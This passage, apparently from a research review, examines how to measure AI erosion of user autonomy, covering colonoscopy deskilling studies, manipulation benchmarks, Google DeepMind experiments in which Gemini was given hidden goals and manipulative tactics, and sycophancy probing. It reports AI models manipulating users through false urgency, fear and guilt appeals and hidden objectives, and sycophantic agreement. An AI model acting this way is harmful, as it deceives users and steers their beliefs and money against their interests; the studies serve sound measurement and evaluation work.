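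*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of a loss of unaided skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection system. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or season could account for some of the fall.

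Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such a system. Among less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. The rates before AI and after its removal did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, the rate changed little (28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after).

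Small samples can't easily explain the disagreement over experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that these doctors' odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a drop as large as the one in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary.

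AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' detection, so another possibility is that they never relied on it, in which case the chain predicts no loss of skill. Neither team measured how much of the visual search doctors left to the AI. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that training with AI improved trainees' later procedures, but it covers only six doctors.

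| Study | Delegation | Practice | Unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Observed, not assigned | Not separated from delegation | Lower with the chat interface, little changed with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Observed in recordings | Fewer errors to resolve alone | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-reported, partly checked against logs | Not measured | Lower, mostly among those who asked for answers |
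| Contractor and Reyes | Observed in logs | Less writing, more reading | Higher |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Lower while AI was in use elsewhere |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | No significant change after removal |

None of these studies tested whether weaker skill leads in turn to more delegation. Shen and Tamkin mention an observational study in which students who were weaker at coding were more likely to ask AI for help, but those students may have been weak before they ever used it. This makes it hard to infer the causal chain from a single survey, because weak students' greater use of AI would make delegation and low skill correlate even if AI did no damage.

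### Component, cause or neither

Offloading can also be a sensible use of a tool. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with AI than without it, and patients benefit if a less experienced doctor finds more polyps with a machine's help. If the machine runs during every procedure, the doctor's unaided skill matters mainly when the machine fails or misses something.

Shen and Tamkin had to decide which skills mattered when they wrote their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, because a programmer can fix a syntax error with a quick AI query or web search. They kept debugging and code reading, which people need in order to check what an AI has written. Liu and colleagues give a different reason for testing fractions. A calculator can do the arithmetic, but a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. In both cases the skill matters because something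 else depends on it. Steering by the stars doesn't matter in this way to someone who has GPS.

Whether offloading belongs in the score therefore depends on the definition and on the task. If autonomy erosion means a loss of ability, offloading is a cause of it, so the unaided test belongs in the score and the delegation log helps explain the result. A team without an unaided test can use the log as a proxy if the report labels it as one.

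If the definition also covers the practice of judging for oneself, some offloading is a component of the erosion. A magistrate's signing of AI-drafted rulings without reading them should count, but her use of AI to format the citations shouldn't. Loss of ability and loss of practice would then be distinct, and reporting them separately would avoid the confusion in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe.

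Much everyday offloading takes away no judgement or skill that the person needs, so it is neither a component nor a cause of eroded autonomy. A team that can't distinguish this kind of offloading from other kinds in its logs should leave offloading out of the total score. Otherwise a developer could improve its score by making an assistant that people use less, even if they kept no more of their skills.

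## Measuring manipulation as conduct and as effect

Manipulation can harm people through the attempt itself, which Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, and through its results, which they call outcome harm. Suppose an assistant invents a deadline to hurry two customers into buying insurance that neither needs, and only one buys it. Both suffer process harm, but only the buyer suffers outcome harm. A third customer who buys the policy after an honest but mistaken explanation loses money without being manipulated.

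Propensity measures process harm as the frequency of manipulative tactics, and efficacy measures outcome harm as the resulting change in people's beliefs or actions.

### Benchmarks of conduct

*DarkBench* (2025) measures only conduct. It covers six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. Its developers wrote prompts to draw out each pattern and had language models generate more, for a total of 660. They gave the prompts to 14 models and had another model judge the replies. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), dark patterns appeared in roughly half of the conversations. Because the prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

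Later benchmarks have extended DarkBench. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) grades how strong the manipulation is, not only whether it is present. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) score 15 strategies from 0 to 10 in four-turn conversations with simulated users. ImpactBench, in which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) test many behaviours, also scores how the assistant behaves towards simulated users, although *AI Watchdog* describes it as extending evaluation to human outcomes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) criticises most manipulation benchmarks as disconnected from what real people do.

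Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter test of conduct in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They ask a model 20 times which of two options it would recommend to a customer, then instruct it to promote the other. In one example, a customer who is short of money must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead, "considering how tight things are right now".

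The results show how much propensity depends on instructions. Nine open models pushed the chosen option in 13.9% of replies with no goal, 54.1% with a plain goal and 69.3% when the prompt also promised points for success. GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%. A propensity score therefore means little unless the developer also reports the instructions. Pushing an option isn't necessarily manipulative, so Jiang and colleagues also had two models judge whether each reply exploited the customer's situation. The judges agreed less about exploitation (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about pushing (0.85).

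### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both conduct and effect in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants rated their position from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, the rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges, and everyone rated their position again. The model had a hidden goal in both chat conditions, with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics under "explicit steering" and not to invent misinformation or deceive under "non-explicit steering". The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare AI advocacy with written advocacy, not with neutral information.

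The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if a participant who started out neutral or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if a participant who started out opposed crossed the midpoint. They also recorded whether participants would commit to something in principle, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether they would give up or risk some of their bonus payment. The charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

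The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Domain | Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Would sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| | Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
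| | Belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| | Invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| | Belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| | Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios relative to the cards. Explicit steering multiplied the odds of a flipped belief by 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health. For strengthened beliefs, the ratios were 4.76, 1.46 and 1.04. By this measure the model was most effective in finance, but the ranking depends partly on the cards' own effect in each domain. The finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, strengthened few people's beliefs, while the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, strengthened many. The explicitly steered model strengthened the beliefs of a smaller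 share of people in finance than in either of the other domains.

Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs about health than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it follow its instructions closely. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

Outcomes also differed by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in 5 of 12. In public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit themselves or their money. However, these comparisons pool people who used the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show that the model's influence varies by country. To show that, the researchers would have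 to compare the odds ratios for each country.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The researchers measured propensity only in the public policy conversations, using a language model to check for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four public policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. This is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

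The direction of the association differed between cues. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the model's favour if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the media. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of correlations they tested. They also didn't assign the cues at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. In that case, appeals to guilt would be associated with failure even if they helped to persuade people.

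Opposite effects could also explain why the overall cue rate predicts so little. The rate is a composite, so cues with opposite effects can cancel out. For example, if maligning a group won over as many people as appealing to fear put off, and the two tactics were equally common, the overall rate would be unrelated to efficacy even though both tactics mattered.

### Whether one trait explains both scores

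A reflective model would treat propensity and efficacy as two signs of an AI model's "manipulativeness", so the two scores should rise together. They didn't clearly do so in the public policy studies, though there are several possible explanations besides the reflective model being wrong.

One possible explanation is that the cue ratings were noisy, since random errors would weaken the correlations between cues and outcomes. The judge model was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and experts agreed with it only slightly (0.15 on the same kind of scale as above). Random errors don't easily explain the comparison between conditions, because the researchers assigned participants at random and the measured cue rates differed more than threefold. But if the judge missed subtle manipulation that was equally common in both conditions, the real difference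 in propensity would be smaller than the measured one.

The conditions differed enough in cue use to make the comparison worthwhile. If cues occurred at random, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 37% under non-explicit steering. But the estimates for outcomes were less precise. For flipped beliefs about public policy, the conditions differed by about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 9.

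The results in the other domains are also consistent with a weak positive relation. All 12 outcomes were at least slightly more common under explicit steering, and the difference was significant for three of them: both belief measures in health and strengthened beliefs in finance. The 12 results aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, and nobody measured cue rates in health or finance. Still, it would be going too far to say that propensity and efficacy are unrelated.

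The studies also tested only one model, whereas a trait of manipulativeness is supposed to explain differences between models. Explicit steering may have changed Gemini's tactics without changing any underlying trait, much as a prompt to reread drafts can change one symptom of dependence without changing the condition. In that case, the reflective model wouldn't predict an increase in efficacy. The public policy result is therefore weaker evidence against a common trait than against the idea that more tactics produce more persuasion.

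CogManip does compare models. Across 13 models and five types of scenario, the total manipulation score correlated at −0.89 with users' resistance, which seems to support a single trait. But GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations, so it may have rated users as less resistant whenever it noticed manipulation. The correlation also differed by strategy: it was −0.81 for emotional blackmail and −0.08 for obfuscation. Simulated users may also affect the assistant's behaviour. In the Google DeepMind team's simulated conversations, explicit steering produced cues in 64.5% of replies, more than twice the rate with real people.

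Other comparisons suggest that the two scores have partly different causes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were better at changing people's opinions on controversial topics. But capable models don't always have a high propensity to manipulate. Yue and colleagues found high manipulation scores in four of the five most capable models they compared. The exception was GPT-5.4, and they suggest that its training or safety constraints made the difference.

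Efficacy also includes the effect of honest persuasion. Under non-explicit steering, fewer than one reply in ten contained a manipulative cue, but 46% of the people who had disagreed with the model about public policy changed sides, compared with 31% with the cards. Much of that difference may come from ordinary argument. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research showing that language models appeal to logic more often than human persuaders do. If arguments cause most of the changes, tripling the number of manipulative cues may hardly affect how many people change sides, even if the cues have some effect.

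To isolate manipulation, researchers should compare a manipulative model with one that argues honestly for the same position. The non-explicit condition is an imperfect substitute, since that model also hid its goal and sometimes used cues. Explicit steering flipped more people than the non-explicit condition did, by about 3 per hundred in public policy, 3 in finance and 14 in health. Health, where the model did worst against the cards, shows the largest effect in this comparison, partly because the non-explicit model was so unpersuasive there.

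A change of mind isn't necessarily a harm, either. In these studies, neither side of a policy debate was clearly worse for the participant. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, summarised by Jiang and colleagues, came closer to measuring harm. GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so user ratings can't replace this kind of experiment.

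### Definitions in law and company policy

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the elements of a breach. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All these conditions must be met, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, but a distorting effect counts even if nobody intended it.

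Akbulut and colleagues describe this definition as based mainly on outcomes, but neither propensity nor efficacy is enough to apply it. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The system would score high on propensity, but under the guidelines it is unlikely to cause significant harm. A model that honestly persuades people to make a bad investment could score high on efficacy without using any banned technique. A regulator therefore needs evidence of the technique, a comparison group to show that decisions changed, and an estimate of the likely harm.

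The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led, treats manipulation as a risk to manage. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), harmful manipulation is one of four risks that need particular attention, and developers who sign the code must write scenarios of how each could arise. They must also estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Propensity helps to estimate likelihood and efficacy helps to estimate severity, so applying the code requires both. Developers are still working out which scenarios to use, and the code's signatories discussed this at a recent meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

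Google DeepMind's own policy focuses mainly on capability. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm reasonably expected to result. Because the concern is misuse, a model that manipulates only when told to could still reach the threshold. Applying this definition therefore requires measuring efficacy under explicit steering. The framework counts only harm beyond what would occur without generative AI, and the information cards provide a comparison of that kind.

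*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) confirms that Google DeepMind uses these experiments to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But the threshold has no numerical value, and for ethical reasons the experiments involved only small stakes. The company must therefore judge for itself whether a given odds ratio could lead to severe harm.

### Combining frequency and effect

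An evaluator can report the two scores separately, multiply them, or fail a model if either is too high. The choice matters for the three invented models below. An attempt at manipulation succeeds if it leads someone to make a decision against their own interest.

| Model | Conversations with a manipulative attempt | Attempts that succeed | Harmful decisions per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
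| A | 30% | 1% | 3 |
| B | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5 |

Multiplying the scores gives the number of harmful decisions, which makes C the worst model. A geometric mean would rank the models in the same order. Multiplication suits the view that manipulation is bad because of its results. It gives no weight to the 297 people in every thousand whom A tries and fails to manipulate.

Now suppose the evaluator fails any model that makes attempts in more than 20% of conversations or succeeds in more than 15% of attempts. A and B fail, and C passes. This rule suits someone who thinks that frequent manipulation is wrong even when it doesn't work, and that a strong ability to manipulate is unacceptable even if the model rarely uses it. A rule that failed only models exceeding both limits would be closer to the structure of Article 5, and all three models would pass it.

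Separate scores suit people who think that process harm and outcome harm are different wrongs, with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Akbulut and colleagues favour this approach. The scores don't settle which model a buyer should choose, but they do show that A's problem is how it behaves and B's is how much it influences people.

Multiplying propensity by efficacy also requires a different measure of efficacy from the one in the Google DeepMind studies. Their figures are averages over all conversations, including those without manipulative cues, so they already reflect how often the model manipulates, and multiplying them by propensity would count frequency twice. An evaluator needs the effect per attempt, which is harder to measure because models don't make their attempts at random.

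Even a correct product of attempt rate and success rate applies only to the instructions used in the test. If a business rewarded model B for sales and its manipulation attempts rose from 2% to 50% of conversations, harmful decisions would rise from 4 to 100 per thousand conversations, assuming the same success rate. Model C would cause 25 per thousand at the same rate of attempts. A company that controls its assistant's instructions can reasonably compare models by the product measured under those instructions. If customers write the instructions, the developer needs to know how often attempts succeed and how frequent they become under the worst instructions a customer might give.

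## Testing whether AI models have a general tendency to erode autonomy

A developer may want to claim that one assistant is better for its users' autonomy than another, whatever they use it for. A single score would support that claim best if the behaviours it measures shared a cause. A model that makes decisions for its users would then also tend to do their homework and agree to be their partner, and a buyer who had tested one behaviour could predict the others. If training produces each behaviour separately, the score is only an index that summarises the behaviours tested.

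### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting in their environment. A model that tends to erode autonomy would score low.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for a recommendation but leaves out an essential fact | 24.2% |
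| Avoid Value Manipulation | Must choose between an odd but harmless value, such as owning only hexagonal furniture, and an ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement in it and asks nothing | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and expects to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Wants guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
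| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes that the model become a friend, partner, adviser or the like | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and picked a varied set of 500 from them. Another model, o3, judged the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for every listed fault, with a minimum score of zero. In one Encourage Learning test, Claude 3 Haiku lost 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no direction for further study. These deductions total 18, so it scored zero, and the first two faults alone would have given the same score. The score for each behaviour is therefore already a composite of faults, and only the relation between the six scores can be interpreted as reflective.

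The choice of judge matters little for ranking models. When three other AI models rejudged 20 of the 25, their rankings on each behaviour correlated with o3's at 0.91 or higher. The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 replies. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement unrelated to Cronbach's (1 is again perfect agreement), o3 reached 0.58 with the average human score, while individual people reached only 0.32 with the average of the others. These figures measure agreement on whether a reply has the listed faults, not whether the faults reduce anyone's agency. The researchers accept that some people would see nothing wrong with a chatbot that agrees to be a companion, and they discourage treating the benchmark as "an objective measure of agency, a leaderboard, or a score to be maximized".

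### How the six behaviours vary together

The averages for three developers suggest a trade-off. Anthropic's models score 25.1% on Avoid Value Manipulation and 59.5% on Defer Important Decisions. Meta's score 56.2% and 30.3%, and xAI's score 52.0% and 17.8%. The correlation is −0.91, but with only three pairs of scores, one at least that strong would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the two measures were unrelated.

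Sturgeon and colleagues also publish every model's score on every behaviour, which allows a better test. The table gives the correlations calculated from those scores across all 25 models.

| | Clarifying questions | Value manipulation | Misinformation | Decisions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value manipulation | 0.00 | | | | |
| Misinformation | 0.85 | 0.00 | | | |
| Decisions | 0.02 | −0.35 | 0.20 | | |
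| Learning | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Social boundaries | −0.15 | −0.65 | −0.17 | 0.51 | −0.10 |

The average correlation between the six behaviours is 0.09, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.37. Noise in the scores can't explain an alpha this low, because with 500 tests per behaviour, nearly all the standard errors are about 2 percentage points or less, while the models' scores on a behaviour have standard deviations of 13 to 28 points. If a general tendency to support autonomy strongly affected all six behaviours, the correlations would be higher.

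Narrower common causes are still possible, and one of them, a readiness to disagree with users, could produce negative correlations. A model with this trait would refuse to make users' decisions and turn down their offers of friendship, but it would also argue with their preferences, such as wanting only hexagonal furniture. The correlations among these behaviours (0.51, −0.35 and −0.65) fit this account. But adding the three scores would make little sense, because the trait would raise two of them and lower the third.

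Even this pattern comes mostly from how Anthropic's eight models differ from other companies' models. Without those eight models, the correlation between decisions and social boundaries falls from 0.51 to 0.15, and the one between value manipulation and social boundaries weakens from −0.65 to −0.17. The apparent trade-off between value manipulation and decisions reverses, with the correlation going from −0.35 to 0.40, though a single Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounts for much of that change.

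Clarifying questions, misinformation and learning form a firmer cluster. Their average correlation is 0.63, which would give a three-item scale an alpha of 0.84. The strongest correlation, between clarifying questions and misinformation, is still 0.85 when Anthropic's models are excluded. Sturgeon and colleagues group these three behaviours with avoiding value manipulation, describing all four as behaviours that tend to go with following instructions. The scores don't support including value manipulation, which is unrelated to the other three.

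### Few models, and many of them related

If the 25 models were independent, any correlation stronger than about 0.40 would be statistically significant, and five of the fifteen are that strong. But 16 of the models come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and models from one company often share training data and methods. If the 25 carried only as much information as eight independent models, the threshold would be 0.71, and only the correlation between clarifying questions and misinformation would be significant. A factor analysis needs far more cases than that. When Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the benchmark results of 29 models in 2023, the comparative fit index was 0.70, well below the conventional minimum of 0.90.

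Models also change quickly. The three Claude 3.5 models, released in 2024, scored between 89% and 94% on Maintain Social Boundaries, while the two Claude 4 models, released in 2025, scored 13% and 24%. Yet the Claude 4 models' scores on Defer Important Decisions, 54% and 58%, were close to those of two of the three older models. This counts against a common cause, because a large drop in one behaviour came with little change in the other. The correlations also depend heavily on when the researchers took their sample. The three Claude 3.5 models supply about 60% of the covariance between social boundaries and decisions, and about as much of that between social boundaries and value manipulation. Both patterns would have been weaker in a sample that started with the Claude 4 generation.

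Versions of a model that share a name can score very differently. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1% on clarifying questions, and the October version scored 66.9%. The October version scored lower after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a request to act as a helpful assistant.

Sühr and colleagues ask what population such a sample represents. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a small number of pretrained models, so adding more doesn't necessarily add independent cases. Companies also choose which models to release. If they held back every model with a low total score, a released model that did badly on one behaviour would have to do well on another. The behaviours would then correlate negatively among released models, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

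Another way to get more cases is to question one model many times. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times and had to drop 18 of its 60 items because the answers never varied. For an item about being inventive, open-mindedness explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers, compared with 36% in people's. Repeated runs of one model also can't show how models differ.

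### When a common factor stands for capability

A large sample of models can still mislead if the models differ in something that affects every score. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and 15 of the tasks loaded most strongly on it. The number of parameters in a model predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, even though it looks like general ability. Kearns argues that such a factor is partly a stand-in for size, a design choice that developers can look up.

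Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks, which averaged 0.64 before Kearns controlled for size and 0.48 after. Whether one factor dominated also depended on how scores were assumed to rise with ability. In a statistical model that let scores level off near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37% of the shared variance, even though the analysis didn't include size. A single dominant factor can therefore come partly from size and partly from the choice of statistical model.

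The same problem may affect the cluster of three behaviours in HumanAgencyBench. Companies seldom publish the size of their models, but they often release a larger and a smaller one together. The 25 models include six such pairs, with the two models in each pair released within about a month of each other. The larger model did better on misinformation in all six pairs, and on clarifying questions and learning in five of six, though some of the gaps are tiny. On value manipulation it did better in only two. Newer models also did better on clarifying questions and misinformation. The five released since May 2025 averaged 70% and 75%, compared with 13% and 31% for the other 20. The correlation between these two behaviours is 0.85 across all 25 models, but 0.56 among those 20.

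A model can correct a false statement only if it can identify it as false, and can ask for a missing fact only if it detects that the fact is missing. The three behaviours may therefore have competence in common rather than any disposition towards users. Scoring them as "respect for autonomy" would credit companies for building more capable models. Competence doesn't guarantee a better total, though, because the five newest models averaged 16% on social boundaries, against 37% for the others.

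### An index of behaviour in counselling

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) built their benchmark from 1,576 real counselling conversations instead of simulated users, and collected 42,230 replies from five models. Clinical experts drew up 20 attributes, five for the client's message and 15 for the model's reply, and trained reviewers highlighted the words that justified each rating. "Cognitive atrophy" here means a pattern of replies that may shift coping, interpretation and decisions from the user to the model. The researchers state that they measure the replies and not atrophy in users, whom they didn't follow over time.

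The Atrophy Risk Index is the average of four scores, for patterns that induce dependency, poorly judged empathy, response style and safety, and five warning flags. It is a composite with weights fixed in advance and isn't presented as a measure of a hidden trait. Data from five models couldn't support much else, because a correlation across five cases has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

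All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations, although their scores came from different behaviours. HumanAgencyBench separates some of the same models much more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 73% in its latest tests, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 36% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38% in earlier tests. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and they could still rank the models in the same order. But anyone who assumed that both benchmarks measured one general tendency would have to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far ahead on HumanAgencyBench when its score on the first benchmark is close to those of the other models.

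Some of the counselling results suggest that developers have trained some behaviours and neglected others. The models adjusted reliably to obvious signs of risk in a client's message, but hardly at all when a client wanted someone to fix the problem. Other behaviours changed together. During a conversation, all five models asked more closed questions, and the number of directive passages roughly doubled between the first and sixth turns. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes this as a gradual shift from the user's reflection to problem solving led by the model. However, the conversation itself could have caused both changes, since clients may want more concrete advice once they have explained their situation.

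### Intervening on a model

Sühr and colleagues give both the reflective and the formative equation for AI testing and share Borsboom's view that an attribute must cause its measurements. They point out that AI researchers can test for such a cause more directly than psychologists can, by changing a model's instructions, training data or internal workings and seeing which behaviours follow.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 either a prompt to support the user's autonomy or a prompt to follow requests directly and without delay. Every model had a higher average under the autonomy prompt, by 6.5 to 21.1 points. But the gap was 30.1 points for decisions and only 2.8 for misinformation, and its pattern differed between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 51.4 points on decisions and lost 8.3 on value manipulation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 3.2 on decisions and 27.1 on value manipulation.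 If the prompt had shifted one trait with the same loadings in every model, the gains should have been in roughly the same proportions in each model. This is only moderate evidence against such a trait, because the autonomy prompt specifically mentioned decisions, values and dependence, and a model that already defers most decisions to the user has little room to improve.

Researchers can also look for a common cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers studying persona vectors have found directions in these activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. Shifting the activations along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour across many conversations. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also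 makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. These findings make a general tendency to erode autonomy plausible because they show that a single internal change can affect very different replies, but they don't show that the six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench depend on such a tendency.

Studies of sycophancy suggest that what looks like a single trait can be several. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreeing with a user's errors and praising the user correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations. They could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other, and the result held across several model families.

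Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, further divided the first of these behaviours into two kinds. In their test conversations, a user states either a falsehood, which the assistant corrects, or a strong opinion, on which the assistant stays neutral. The user then objects, and the researchers record whether the model gives in. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise one kind of giving in from the model's activations and tested it on the other kind. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

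In Google's Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.98 on those and 0.91 on opinions. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of probe scored 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were also nearly the same in Gemma (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction) but almost at right angles in Llama (−0.11). Steering Llama with one combined direction could reduce its rate of giving in on opinions to 14% before too many replies stopped making a clear choice, while steering with two separate directions reduced it to 7%.

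Baez and colleagues warn that their two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and two fairly small models are a narrow basis for generalising. But if the difference between the models is real, any score that compares models has a problem. A "sycophancy" total could measure one thing in Gemma and a mixture of two in Llama, which is a failure of measurement invariance. A score for autonomy erosion covers much more varied behaviour, so its builder has even less reason to assume that every model has the same structure.

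### A factor across models and a mechanism within one

A shared mechanism inside each model doesn't guarantee a common factor across models. For example, a single internal direction in each of three models might control both decisions and social boundaries, so that steering along it raises both scores by ten points. Separate training could still leave the first model with scores of 20 and 60, the second with 40 and 40, and the third with 60 and 20, so that the two behaviours correlate at −1 across the models.

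Scores can also correlate when the behaviours they measure have nothing in common internally, for example if the companies that train their models to defer decisions also train them to maintain boundaries. Something like this may explain the newest results in HumanAgencyBench. With no system prompt, the two Claude models from 2026 average 71% and 73%, and none of the other seven exceeds 44%. A factor that separated Claude from the rest could reflect company policy rather than a general tendency.

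The evidence needed depends on the claim. A buyer who wants to predict five behaviours from a test of the sixth needs evidence of a factor that holds across the models on sale, whatever produces it. A developer who expects one fix to improve all six behaviours needs evidence of a mechanism within the model, which correlations between companies' products can't provide.

A training experiment could test the mechanism directly. Researchers could train many copies of one base model, each to improve one of the six behaviours chosen at random, and then test every copy on the other five. If training on decisions also improved social boundaries and learning, and training on either of those improved decisions, a reflective score for that base model would become credible. If each copy improved only on the behaviour it was trained for, the six scores should stay separate. The researchers would have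 to repeat the experiment on several base models, since Gemma and Llama seem to differ even on a behaviour as narrow as sycophancy.

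## Weighting and combining components into an index

A team whose components don't share a cause may still need to combine them into a single number, for instance to rank assistants for a school or to follow one product from year to year. The standard guide to building such a composite is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries. It covers ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. It leaves the relation between cause and effect indicators to a future edition, so it explains how to build an index but not whether a construct calls for one.

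### From a definition to a common scale

The first step is to define the concept and its sub-groups, then choose components based on that definition rather than on the available data. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* criticizes indices for too often mixing inputs with outputs, such as adding research spending to the number of new products to measure innovation performance. An autonomy index that adds delegated work to lost skill has the same fault. The index's developers also have to decide whether the assistant's conduct, the user's habits and the user's remaining abilities need separate sub-scores.

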